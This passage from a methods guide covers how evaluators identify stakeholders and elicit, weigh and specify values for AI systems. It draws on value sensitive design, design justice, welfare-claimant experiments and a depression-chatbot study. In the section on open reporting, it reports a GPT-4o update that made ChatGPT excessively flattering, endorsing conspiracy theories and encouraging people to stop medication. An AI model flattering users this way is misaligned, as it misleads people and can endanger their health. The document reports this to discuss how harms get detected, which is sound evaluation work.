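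They test two repairs. The first, taken from research on organisations, counts only "legitimate" stakeholders, people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, because he isn't a paying client and is owed only the basic duties owed to everyone. It includes the alien, because voters chose it to make policy about such tools.

Even with this repair, the prison owner could get back on the list by buying a licence for the tool, because he would then have a contract. Someone with a financial interest could therefore still buy a place. The argument for the alien also needs a further premise. An election gives the alien authority over the tool, but the new definition requires the system to have an obligation to the alien. The missing premise could be that whoever runs the tool has a duty to answer to lawmakers.

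The other repair keeps VSD's definition and adds a rule from critical race theory, a body of thought about how racism works through laws and institutions. The rule is that designers should put the perspectives of systematically marginalised people first. A previously convicted defendant from a racial minority is a stakeholder because the tool affects his sentence, and the rule ranks him above the prison owner, who remains a stakeholder. The rule does not help the legislator, and it would not settle a dispute between the defendant and a neighbour from the same minority who fears that he will rob her again.

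VSD's defenders have a good reply to the second premise. Its "if and only if" combines two claims, that every stakeholder's perspective should be valued, which includes the prison owner, and that nobody else's should be, which excludes the legislator. VSD probably makes neither. Friedman and colleagues ask for reasons why some groups are not engaged, which would be pointless if every stakeholder had to be consulted. They also treat law and policy as part of what is designed alongside the technology, so an investigator has reason to talk to lawmakers whether or not the tool affects them. Their analysis covers institutions too, so a legislature could count as a stakeholder even if none of its members did.

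Listing the prison owner doesn't commit the evaluator to serving his interests, and it may even be useful. An evaluator who has noted that the owner profits when the tool errs towards prison will know to ask whether he lobbied for the tool.

Ajmani and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that no designer will now think it moral to consult the prison owner, but they object that the reason for refusing comes from the designer's intuitions when the concept should supply it. They are right that VSD requires reasons but gives little guidance on which reasons are good. The owner is strongly affected, and an evaluator he paid could cite Friedman and colleagues' advice in his favour. A project publicly committed to fair sentencing would have grounds to reject that argument, but the commitment has to come from outside VSD, such as from a political theory or the law. VSD can help identify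 stakeholders, but ranking them requires an ethical argument, which the evaluator should make openly.

### Leadership by the people most burdened

Signatories to the Design Justice Network's principles commit to centring the voices of those affected and working towards outcomes that communities lead and control. Costanza-Chock goes further in *Design Practices* (2022), arguing that the people most affected should lead the design process and that communities should own both the process and its results. By this standard, hiring a more diverse team or holding a few consultation meetings wouldn't be enough.

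One reason to count users' judgement is that they know things about their needs that others may not. Eric von Hippel, who studies how users invent and modify products, observed that explaining a need to a manufacturer takes time and effort, so people often find it easier to alter the product themselves. Costanza-Chock adds that explaining is harder when the user and the manufacturer lead very different lives. In 2016 the dating app Tinder responded to pressure from users by adding gender labels beyond "man" and "woman". The new labels appeared on profiles, but the settings that decided who saw whom still had only the original two. An evaluator with a checklist might have confirmed that the labels were there and passed the feature, but a nonbinary user trying to meet someone would have found the fault in minutes.

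A firm may understand a small group's needs and still build for larger or richer ones, so design justice calls for control as well as consultation. Participatory design began in Scandinavia with trade unionists who wanted a say over how new machines changed their jobs. Costanza-Chock writes that companies in the United States have sometimes reduced it to a way of gathering product ideas. To evaluate a hiring screener under design justice, the evaluator would go to an existing organisation of job seekers, ask what its members are working on, and offer to help. The members might want to know why they never get a reply, which a study of the software's accuracy might not cover.

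Putting this into practice requires deciding who is most burdened. Disabled applicants, older applicants and people with criminal records could each claim to be, and the evaluator has to choose before the evaluation has shown whom the screener harms. The evaluator can make a provisional choice from complaints and earlier research, and change it if the results show that another group is more burdened. It is better to admit that the choice is provisional than to let the first group consulted decide whether others should be included.

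The evaluator also has to consider who speaks for a community. Often it is an organiser with a flexible job, good English and experience of meetings, which most members may lack. The members may not have elected her. The evaluator can ask how the organisation picks its spokespeople, whether members can replace them and who has stopped coming. Talking to more than one organisation helps, as does a standing council like the one in Amsterdam described in a later section. Putting everyone in the same room doesn't make them equal. *Design Practices* notes that some participants in a workplace project will feel they have more power than others.

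People with the same burden also disagree. Some deaf job seekers might want captions on an automated video interview, while others might want employers to stop using video interviews. The Network's principle that everyone is an expert based on their own experience gives no way to choose between these positions. An evaluator who reports only what "the deaf community" wants has chosen a side without saying so, and would do better to report both positions and how many people held each.

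Lived experience is better evidence on some questions than on others. A rejected applicant knows what months without work did to her, but she can't tell from a standard email whether software or a recruiter turned her down, so somebody still has to examine the logs. Design justice allows for this, since a community that leads an evaluation can bring in a statistician, much as a client instructs a lawyer.

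The most practical difficulty is the amount of work panel members have to do. Twelve job seekers who meet for two hours a week over ten weeks give 240 hours, and they are likely to have little money or time to spare. Their organisation may get the same request from several universities in a year. Pay, childcare and a promise to stop asking once there is enough evidence all reduce the burden. Costanza-Chock would add a share of the credit and any profits, which the usual methods of user testing barely address. Even a well-paid panel may reasonably feel that it is repairing somebody else's product. Panel members have a good reason to refuse if an employer won't commit in advance to acting on their findings.

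### Where to find "the public"

A screener affects a fairly definite set of applicants, but a general chatbot may affect almost anyone, so evaluators tend to say they want feedback from "the public". *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes a two-day meeting on public feedback that the computer scientist Jessica Dai ran at the University of California, Berkeley, and distinguishes several publics that researchers can reach.

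Users are one group whose judgement can count. Their chat logs and forum posts show what they do with a system without a researcher's prompting, which Dai's colleagues call "naturalistic" evidence. Dai and her co-authors studied posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum and found that those about therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The posts could not establish how common such use was or what caused the growth. Logs also leave out why someone used a system, what happened afterwards, and anyone who isn't a user. A hiring screener's logs, for example, would record the recruiters' work in detail but not how applicants felt about being scored.

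Paid study participants give researchers more control, because researchers can ask each of them the same question and then ask for their reasons, but the setting is artificial. Dai also worries about who takes part. A typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is hard to say how that affects who signs up. A sample can match the population by age and sex and still consist mostly of people willing to fill in surveys for that money.

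Opinion polls have the same problem, because they give everyone equal weight however much or little the system affects them. If 20% of respondents receive welfare benefits and 80% don't, the average answer about a welfare algorithm will mostly reflect the views of people the algorithm doesn't assess. Dai would still trust polls to about one significant figure, which is enough to reveal a large gap. One speaker at the Berkeley meeting presented polls in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that polled only its customers would have missed this difference.

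Open reporting instead lets anyone who thinks a system has harmed them come forward. Its great advantage is that people can raise problems no evaluator thought to ask about. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. A later section covers how to collect and combine such reports.

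That fault affected nearly everybody and produced funny or alarming screenshots. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that ChatGPT appeared to have caused in people close to them. Dai and colleagues saw no equally decisive response. This problem was harder to fix, but they suspect that where the stories appeared also mattered. Thousands of reposts on Twitter looked like evidence of a general fault, while long Reddit threads and magazine features looked like accounts of individual misfortune. A failure that affects few people and doesn't produce striking screenshots may get no attention at all.

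Unequal reporting can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a lender's software harms 100 English-speaking customers and 200 customers who speak little English. Half of the first group report the harm, but only one in ten of the second group do. The lender receives 50 reports from the first group and 20 from the second, and concludes that English speakers have the bigger problem. Dai and colleagues describe options for the administrator of a reporting system, such as assuming a limit on how far reporting rates differ and checking whether the conclusion still holds, or seeking outside information, for instance by verifying a sample of the reports. The administrator also decides who may report. If a hospital takes complaints about its AI note-taker only from doctors, it won't hear from patients.

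Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly have a generic public in mind. Political theorists also speak of "counterpublics", a term associated with Nancy Fraser, which are groups where marginalised people work out their own view of a problem apart from the wider public and often against it. Job seekers who compare rejection letters might form one, because they can discover that the same software turned them all down, but thousands of people filling in a complaints form separately do not.

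Reaching people also achieves little if they can only answer questions someone else has chosen. In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao (2024) observe that most projects that call themselves democratic ask people to rate or rank the quality of a model's answers. A volunteer can say that answer A is better than answer B, but has no way to say that a machine shouldn't be answering at all. *Experimental Publics* draws a related distinction between instrumental and deliberative feedback, roughly between using people to find faults and letting them debate what should count as a fault.

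### What outsiders get wrong about benefit recipients

An evaluator who can't reach the people most affected might ask others to imagine their position. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three experiments that tested how well this works. The 3,249 participants were in the United States and Britain, and some received welfare benefits.

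In the first two experiments, participants read about an AI program that would decide benefit claims faster than public servants but would usually reject more people wrongly. In the American version, for example, it might cut one to six weeks from an eight-week wait and make 5 to 30% more wrongful rejections. For each combination, participants marked a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). Dong and colleagues asked some participants to answer for themselves and others to answer as a member of the opposite group would.

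| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share receiving benefits | 20% | 48% |
| Claimants' willingness to let AI decide, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guess about claimants (95% confidence interval) | 6.4 points too high (4.4 to 8.4) | 4.2 points too high (2.6 to 5.7) |
| Claimants' guess about non-claimants (95% confidence interval) | 4.8 points too low (0.5 to 9.2) | 0.9 points too low (2.7 too low to 0.9 too high) |

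Though small on a 100-point scale, the errors are large compared with the real difference between the groups. In Britain, claimants were 5.7 points less willing than non-claimants, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. These averages imply that non-claimants predicted a difference of only 1.5 points, about a quarter of the true one. In the United States, they predicted no difference. Non-claimants seem to have assumed that claimants felt much as they did.

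British participants also had a reason to try, since each guess within five points of the other group's average earned them an extra £0.03. This bonus was small, but the whole survey paid only £1.60. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew current claimants or expected to claim in future.

Dong and colleagues describe the insight as asymmetric because claimants understood non-claimants better than non-claimants understood them. The British result supports this well. The American result is weaker evidence, because claimants there also made a sizeable error and only about 95 of them made guesses. Their guess was also close to their own group's average, so they too may have been projecting their own views.

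In the third experiment, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, and about 9% less weight to accuracy. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both. Claimants underestimated how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants, but made no statistically significant error about speed. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. The experiment couldn't identify those things, because the programs differed only in speed and accuracy.

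Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the press release for the study, says that outsiders overestimate how far claimants trust AI. The study's scale measured only whether people would rather have an AI program or a public servant decide a claim. Someone who trusts the software might still prefer the public servant because she wants to explain her circumstances in person. All the participants were recruited through Prolific, an online service, and they judged imaginary programs. Claimants who never use such a service could differ from non-claimants more or less than the claimants in the study did.

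### Using stand-ins

The study casts doubt on evaluations that rely on empathy. Product teams often use personas, which are invented users with a name, a photograph and a short biography. *Design Practices* reports some evidence that personas keep a team focused on the intended use. Costanza-Chock accepts that they may be worthwhile when they rest on careful research or when community members write them, but found no systematic study of whether diverse personas lead to less discriminatory products. One website generates personas at random. A team that consults "Maria, 34, single mother" may believe that it has included single mothers when it has only consulted its own assumptions.

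Acting out somebody's situation can also mislead. In disability simulations, people who can walk briefly use a wheelchair to learn what it is like. They lack a regular user's skills, so they tend to overestimate how much the disability limits people. They may also suggest improvements to the wheelchair when wheelchair users would have asked for a ramp. Costanza-Chock cites a meta-analysis that discredits the practice.

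Ajmani and colleagues use thought experiments, which can show what follows from a definition of "stakeholder". They call it invalid to use them in place of interviews to find out what stakeholders think.

Stand-ins are sometimes unavoidable. Friedman and colleagues accept advocates when the affected people can't take part and nobody from the group can represent them. A children's charity, for example, will have to speak for toddlers. Dong and colleagues tested members of the public, so their results don't show that a welfare adviser who sees claimants every day would make the same mistakes. But given those results, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that personal acquaintance is enough.

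An evaluator can check a stand-in much as Dong and colleagues checked their participants. Before relying on a careers adviser to speak for applicants, the employer could ask her to predict how they would answer ten questions about the screener, then put the same questions to fifty applicants. If her predictions are close on nine questions but badly wrong on the one about employment gaps, she can still help draft the interview questions, and the evaluator knows to ask the applicants themselves about employment gaps.

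## Finding out what people value and handling conflicts

An evaluator who has found the right people won't learn much by asking them "What do you value?" Most applicants, recruiters and vendors would say fairness, privacy or respect. People also have ideas about many subjects that they can't describe when asked directly, as Friedman and colleagues point out. Value sensitive design (VSD) therefore uses stories, particular cases and choices between options to find out what people value.

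### Ways of eliciting values

Value source analysis is a good first step because it requires the evaluator to examine her own values. She lists the values the project has publicly committed to, those she and her colleagues hold personally, and those of each stakeholder group, then marks the differences. The designers of UrbanSim, a simulation for planning land use and transport, personally leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat environmental and economic concerns even-handedly, so they regularly reviewed whether it did. An evaluator who dislikes automated hiring could similarly ask a colleague who favours it to go through her interview questions.

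She still has to find out what the stakeholders value, and the usual method is a semi-structured interview, in which she prepares questions but also follows up anything unexpected. An interviewer who took Friedman and colleagues' advice might question a job applicant about a hiring screener in this order:

1. Ask for a judgement about one feature. "Is it all right or not all right that the software lowers your score because of a gap in your work history?"
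2. Ask why, and then ask why again about the answer.
3. Describe two people who disagree, and ask which of them the applicant is closer to. One might like automated decisions because waiting is stressful, while the other would wait longer for a person to read the application.
4. Change one detail at a time. The applicant might accept software that reads her CV, hesitate about her public social media posts and refuse to let it read her private messages.

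The second "why" is easy to skip, but it can change the result. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person judging a video system that lets relatives check on her. She is happy for her family to know that she has visitors, but not who they are. When the interviewer asks why, she explains that she might have a new friend and that this is none of her family's business. A system that showed only that somebody was there might suit everyone.

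Interviews are the best choice when the evaluator needs to know people's reasons, but the answers take a long time to analyse. Researchers often sort the answers with a coding manual, which defines each category and gives a few sample answers. The manual for one study of cameras in a public square was 36 pages long.

A value scenario is a short story about life after many people have used a technology for some time, including people who never chose to use it. In one example, a father gives in to pressure from a colleague and secretly installs an app that lets him read his teenage son's messages and listen through the phone's microphone. He finds this comforting, but he also learns a good deal about his son's best friend, whose parents never agreed to the monitoring. When the son finds out, he throws the phone away and stops talking to his father. The researchers wrote about 20 such stories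 to explore the subject before they interviewed any parents or teenagers.

Stakeholders can write the stories too. In another project, researchers asked homeless young people, and the police officers and service providers who dealt with them, to write about how a mobile phone could keep a homeless young person safe. One young man wrote that he would use his phone to record police officers who harassed him. A young woman wrote that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking, even a broken one, made dangerous drivers less likely to stop. Another man thought a phone might make things worse, because anyone who called the police could get beaten up later. A questionnaire about safety features would probably have missed all three. Scenarios are most useful for new technologies and for harms that build up slowly. They show only that a harm is conceivable, so the evaluator needs other evidence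 of how common it is.

Envisioning Cards are a quicker option for a team that hasn't yet spoken to anyone. Each of the 32 cards has a picture and a theme on one side and an activity on the other. The themes fall under stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (how widely people use the technology). A card about people finding new uses for a technology might lead a team to ask what would happen if an employer reused old screening scores to choose whom to lay off.

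*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for AI with 24 cards that pair values with possible harms. The first version was a website, and the 30 designers who tried it liked the content but didn't want to leave their usual software. The second version worked inside an online whiteboard and added a map on which designers placed conflicting values side by side. After twelve designers tested it, the researchers concluded that it encouraged designers to think about values and anticipate harms. They didn't test whether the resulting products harmed fewer people. Cards also collect only the team's own guesses, so they are better used to prepare for interviews than to replace them.

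### A study of chatbots and depression

In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi (2025) combined several of these techniques to find out what people with depression want from a chatbot and how it might harm them. People find it hard to judge a technology they have barely used, so the researchers built a chatbot called Zenny, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for participants to try.

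The researchers recruited 17 adults in the United States, aged 18 to 66, through a national registry of health volunteers. All said a clinician had diagnosed them with major depression, and all had used AI chatbots before. In a video interview of about an hour, each participant first described living with depression, then talked to Zenny about up to four situations: setting small goals, telling a trusted person about the depression, leaving the house regularly and finding a new therapist. The situations came from earlier research in which people with depression described how they managed it. Participants could skip any that didn't apply to them and could ask Zenny their own questions. The interviewer asked about their impressions and worries during the conversation. To protect participants, the researchers left out crises such as suicidal thoughts.

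Yoo and colleagues then looked for recurring themes in the interviews and chat logs. They identified five values and worked out how a chatbot might threaten each one.

| Value | What participants wanted | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Informational support | Practical advice | Wrong information, or advice that ignores a person's circumstances |
| Emotional support | Comfort and encouragement | Relying on the chatbot and becoming more isolated |
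| Personalisation | Advice that suits the individual | Having to reveal more sensitive information |
| Privacy | Control over who learns about their condition | Not realising how much the system can infer |
| Crisis management | A safe response in an emergency | Turning to a chatbot that can't handle one |

Some of these harms had already happened. Before the study, a participant with borderline personality disorder had asked ChatGPT how many people with the condition die by suicide, and it had answered around 80%. She thought it had confused attempts with deaths. Zenny advised another participant to stay active, which was difficult because fibromyalgia caused them chronic pain. That participant still compared Zenny to "having a peer support person in your pocket". Several others also liked it but didn't want it to replace people.

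Participants also complained that Zenny produced lists of advice before it had any information about them. Yet many of them tried to reveal as little as possible online. They searched in private browsing windows, kept separate email addresses for medical matters, or asked a chatbot for "depression coping skills" without mentioning that they had depression. A chatbot can give better advice to people who tell it more, but they also risk more harm if the information reaches an employer or insurer. Newer models probably make fewer factual mistakes than GPT-4o did, but they don't remove this conflict between personalisation and privacy.

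The study has limits that matter for anyone who copies it. Only two participants were men, and people too wary to try a chatbot were ineligible. Each participant used Zenny only briefly, so the study couldn't test whether using it for several months would make them lonelier. In three of the four situations, Yoo and colleagues also told participants to get advice or tips, or to brainstorm goals, and they acknowledge that this largely explains why participants sought information.

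Participants and researchers also disagreed about the technology itself. Most participants were enthusiastic, while Yoo and colleagues were hesitant to endorse it. Experts often warn that language models are biased, but participants rarely mentioned bias, perhaps because it is hard to see in one person's conversations with a chatbot. Interviews are good at finding the harms people notice, but evaluators need other methods to find the rest.

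### Value dams and flows

Groups often want different things from the same system. In the welfare experiments in the previous section, for example, claimants cared less about speed than non-claimants did. People can also mean different things by the same word. Yoo and colleagues cite research in which privacy experts focused on encryption and strong passwords, while ordinary users worried about breaches of health privacy law and about companies exploiting them.

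In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before a user starts typing. Respondents cared most about privacy and freedom from bias. The depression study's participants also cared about privacy but seldom brought up bias. The two studies covered different subjects and used different methods, so this difference may be due more to the questions than to the participants.

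Value dams and flows is a method for choosing between options when people disagree. The evaluator surveys stakeholders about specific features or policies. She removes any option that even a small share of them strongly oppose (the dams), then prioritizes the remaining options that a large share want (the flows). Miller and colleagues developed the method while designing a system for sharing code at a large software company. Employees objected to a log of who had searched for what, but wanted to know how often colleagues used the code they had contributed. The designers dropped the first feature and kept the second.

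Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have treated objections from about 7 to 10% of people as enough to block an option, but they call the right threshold an open question.

Suppose a landlord wants software to decide which repairs are most urgent. Under option A, the software ranks every request immediately and nobody checks the ranking. Under option B, the software suggests a ranking and a staff member decides, which takes two days longer. An evaluator surveys all 40 tenants, who can favour both options. Thirty favour A and six strongly object to it. Twenty-two favour B and one strongly objects to it.

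The six objectors are 15% of the tenants. If the evaluator sets the threshold at 10%, she removes A and the landlord adopts B. If she sets it at 20%, she keeps both options and A wins because more tenants favour it. The tenants give the same answers in both cases, so her choice of threshold decides the result.

Suppose the six people who object to A are six of the building's eight disabled tenants. A broken lift is a nuisance to most of their neighbours, but it can trap a wheelchair user on the fourth floor, and the six doubt that the software will take this into account. Three quarters of the disabled tenants object to A, and none of the other 32 do. If the evaluator counts objections separately in each group, she removes A even with a threshold of 20%.

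| Veto rule | Option A | Option B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all tenants | 15% object, removed | 2.5% object, kept | B |
| 20% of all tenants | 15% object, kept | 2.5% object, kept | A |
| 20% of disabled tenants, or of the others | 75% of disabled tenants object, removed | At most 12.5% of either group object, kept | B |
| 10% of disabled tenants, or of the others | 75% of disabled tenants object, removed | Removed if the one objector is disabled, otherwise kept | Neither, or B |

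The last row shows the problem with counting by group. In any group of fewer than ten people, a single objector passes a 10% threshold. The evaluator could have divided the tenants by age, by floor or by whether they pay their rent on time, and each division would give a veto to different people. Disability is a much better reason for special protection than late rent, but the survey can't show that, so the evaluator needs an argument about what a landlord owes to people who can't use the stairs.

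The threshold is a moral choice too. A high threshold lets the majority impose a serious harm on a few people for a small convenience, while a low one lets a few people deny everyone else something harmless. It also matters why people object. If six tenants had opposed an option because it gave refugee families the same priority as everyone else, the 10% rule would have let them veto it out of prejudice. The evaluator should therefore interview objectors before counting them.

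### Conflicts that counting can't settle

Sometimes the best response is to change the options. Kozlovski (2022), in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, describes two ways to do this, both from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. Innovation means inventing an option that avoids the conflict. The landlord could let the software rank ordinary requests and have staff handle any request that affects access. Respecification means interpreting a value differently. Van de Poel's example is biofuel, which can reduce greenhouse gas emissions but may use crops that people need for food. Requiring that biofuels not compete with food at all would exclude the fuels now available, while requiring that they compete as little as possible would favour those that do less damage. This makes a decision possible by lowering the standard, and people who are short of food might reasonably object.

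If no new option is available, the evaluator may face values that have no common unit. Kozlovski imagines two nuclear reactors. One scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, and the other scores 3 and 9. Both totals are 12, but comparing them is meaningless unless someone can say how much sustainability a unit of security is worth. If a score of 3 for security is unacceptably low, the first reactor is better. Without such a limit, neither reactor may be better, and they may not be equally good either. Kozlovski argues that VSD needs a name for this relation and borrows the term "parity" from recent work in value theory.

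Dams and flows can hide this problem because votes do have a common unit. Thirty supporters outnumber 22, but that doesn't make two days' convenience for many people worth more than one tenant's freedom to leave her home.

In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied value sensitive design (VSD) to AI. They found that researchers rarely used an explicit method to resolve conflicts between values. Only one study reported repeating any phase of the work, although VSD's founders describe the method as iterative.

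### From what people value to what is right

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2010 that VSD has no method for separating "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Some researchers' lists of values lend her argument some support, since they have included morning tea and a walk in the woods, according to *Value-sensitive design and global digital health*.

Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, develop her criticism. Their argument goes roughly like this:

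1. Interviews and surveys can establish that people hold certain values.
2. The fact that people hold a value doesn't show that they should hold it, or that anyone should act on it.
3. Designers and evaluators have to decide what should happen, particularly when values conflict.
4. They therefore need a moral premise that interviews and surveys can't provide, and VSD doesn't provide one either.

Jacobs and Huldtgren call omitting this premise the naturalistic fallacy. The argument would hold even if every culture shared the value in question. They conclude that anyone who uses VSD should add an explicit ethical theory, and they consider three types of theory.

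Grand theories, such as utilitarianism, start from one general principle and are often too abstract to settle a particular case. Someone told to maximise well-being still has to work out how to compare a faster answer for 30 tenants with a greater risk of confinement for six. Another approach compares each new case with cases that people already agree about. But any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so this approach needs a principle for deciding which similarities matter.

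Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer "mid-level" theories, which consist of several principles for one area of life, such as respect for autonomy in medical research. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both accept that principle for different reasons, which helps a team whose members disagree about philosophy. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. People then specify who must do what, for whom and when. For example, the landlord could turn justice towards disabled tenants into a rule that no tenant may wait more than a day for the repair of a fault that traps them at home. The evaluator could test option A against that rule regardless of how many tenants objected.

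The main weakness of mid-level theories, which Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge, is that people specify and rank the principles differently. The landlord might say that speed for all 40 tenants matters more. Someone using a theory still has to make the moral choice, but must give reasons that others can dispute. Jacobs and Huldtgren also let practitioners choose their theory, so a landlord could pick whichever one favoured his plan. Practitioners could reduce this risk by naming their theory before collecting any results, and then checking whether a rival theory would lead to a different verdict.

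Cociancig and Heuer report Friedman and Hendry's reply to this criticism. Friedman and Hendry decline to commit VSD to one theory because moral discussion is "rife with disagreement", and they regard VSD's openness as a strength. Researchers can add a theory that suits their subject, as Aimee van Wynsberghe did when she used the ethics of care to assess healthcare robots. This is a reasonable defence of VSD as a set of tools, but it works only if researchers add a theory. Of the 37 AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, two took their values from an explicit theory.

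Elicitation is still useful despite this criticism, because it can uncover facts that matter under almost any moral theory. For example, tenants are the people to ask about whether a broken lift traps some of them at home. Jacobs and Huldtgren agree that stakeholders can help identify which values matter, but they object to treating stakeholders' answers as the final judgment.

Another proposal is to add virtue ethics, which concerns what makes a good life and the qualities of character people need to live one. For a hiring screener, it would mean considering whether recruiters who rely on scores become less attentive to applicants, which neither group might think to mention. Reijers and Gordijn combined virtue ethics with VSD in a study of military drones. In *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) applied virtue ethics to social media. They chose principles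 from Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine on human dignity and the good of society, and described seven existing features that supported them. They discussed these features with 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who thought most of the features fitted the principles and liked how they encouraged deliberate conversation.

That is some evidence that designers can put virtue ethics into practice, but it doesn't show that people outside the tradition should accept its virtues. Conwill and colleagues note that Aristotelian, Buddhist, Confucian and other traditions have different priorities, and they hope other researchers will try these traditions. An evaluator who picks a tradition is also choosing many of the values she will use to judge the system, before hearing from any stakeholders.

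### The dispute over universal values

Other critics object that VSD already brings in too many of the researcher's own values. Its founders published a list of values that technology often affects, which now has 13 entries, including privacy, autonomy, freedom from bias, calmness and environmental sustainability. A researcher who starts with this list may fit whatever people tell her into its categories.

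Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues made this objection on the basis of three case studies. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (Kegalle, Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports that they wanted researchers to study people's lives first and define the values afterwards. Alan Borning and Michael Muller added in 2012 that VSD overemphasised universal values and gave researchers too much authority to say what matters. They also criticised researchers for writing in an impersonal voice that made the researchers' own judgements look like neutral findings. Borning was himself a VSD researcher who had worked on UrbanSim and later co-wrote Friedman and colleagues' survey of VSD methods.

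People can use the same word to mean different things. Kegalle and colleagues cite research on long-distance Arabic relationships in which the meaning of privacy, trust and intimacy depended heavily on culture. An evaluator who asked those couples to rate "privacy" from one to five could easily misread their ratings.

VSD's founders once held that at least some values are universal, but Friedman and Hendry now say that VSD has no definitive answer on whether any are. Friedman and colleagues defend the list of values as a starting point that can help a team see what is at stake and persuade sceptical managers that values belong in the discussion. They also warn that it is incomplete and that people can misuse it to favour the listed values over others. Jacobs and Huldtgren think it doesn't matter whether any values are universal, because the answer wouldn't tell anyone what to do when two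 of them conflict.

The list's influence is hard to measure. In Cociancig and Heuer's review, autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15. For most of the listed values, researchers took them from literature or theory more often than from stakeholders. But no study addressed universal usability, which is also on the list, so researchers evidently don't go through it item by item.

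Starting without a list of values doesn't keep the researcher's views out either. Yoo and colleagues drew their five values from interviews, but they had written the situations that participants discussed. They dealt with this partly by describing themselves. The first author has lived with chronic mental health conditions and volunteers for a patient advocacy organisation, and the team says its commitment to protecting such people made it cautious about the technology. Readers can take that into account when deciding how much weight to give the list of harms.

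An evaluator can use both approaches by first asking applicants to describe their experience of the screener in their own words, and only then showing them the list and asking whether anything on it matters to them. Some might recognise freedom from bias as a concern they hadn't thought to raise. The evaluator should record which values applicants brought up themselves and which came from the list, because an applicant who agrees that a listed value matters gives weaker evidence than one who describes a job she lost.

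## Turning values into criteria that can be checked

An evaluator may learn from interviews that people who were refused benefits care about dignity, but she can't test a welfare office's software for dignity directly. She needs criteria, which are checkable statements of what a system or its operator must do for a value to count as respected. Turning dignity into a criterion takes several decisions, and people can reasonably disagree about each one. If she writes them down, an applicant or a vendor can at least see which one to dispute.

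### Van de Poel's values hierarchy

Ibo van de Poel has studied how designers get from a value to something they can build. His *Design for values* (2024) distinguishes conceptualisation, which means defining a value, from specification, which means working out what it requires in a particular setting.

His example of privacy shows why the definition matters. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app should let users decide who sees what, and change their minds later. Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as "contextual integrity", meaning that information should go only where the norms of its setting allow. Developers would then have to build in rules that, for example, let a doctor see a diagnosis but keep it from an employer. An app that keeps medical records for ten years with each user's informed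 permission does badly on secrecy but could do well on control, so an evaluator can't say whether it passes without first choosing a definition.

Van de Poel proposes specifying values through a "values hierarchy" with three levels: values at the top, norms in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. Norms are what people should do or achieve to respect a value in a particular setting. Design requirements are specific enough to build to, and they can serve as criteria in an evaluation.

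Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of one of his lectures, uses the example of housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and two of the norms are that hens should have enough living space and laying nests. The requirements for living space include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area, both of which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

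Specification means moving down the hierarchy. For example, a designer turns "enough living space" for a hen into a number. She can't deduce the number from the phrase, which is compatible with 450 cm², 600 cm² or much larger areas. She needs to know about hens and judge how much discomfort is acceptable.

A specific requirement exists for the sake of something more general, so an evaluator can trace it back to a value by asking what it is for. Someone who reads in a regulation that farmers must provide 450 cm² of floor area per hen can ask why, and arrive at living space and then at welfare. The relation runs only one way, because nobody wants hens to fare well for the sake of floor area. Evaluators often have to start with specific features because the system already exists. For example, hiring software might hide every application that scores below 70. The evaluator might find that the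 cut-off exists to save recruiters' time, and that no feature of the product exists for the sake of applicants.

An upward link establishes a requirement's purpose, but the requirement may still fail to achieve it. The required floor area of 450 cm² is meant to provide living space, yet it is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. When Van de Poel introduced the hierarchy in 2013, he proposed two tests of a specification. Each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be enough to respond to it properly. A cage with the required floor area but no nest fails the second test. The European Union banned traditional battery cages from 1 January 2012, according to a report on poultry farming by Wageningen UR, a Dutch agricultural research centre. The ban applied even to cages that met every required measurement.

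Software can have the same problem. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, starts with the value of autonomy, derives the norm that a system should not steer users' decisions, and then requires the system to always show the available options. A developer could meet that requirement with a list so long that most users choose whatever is at the top.

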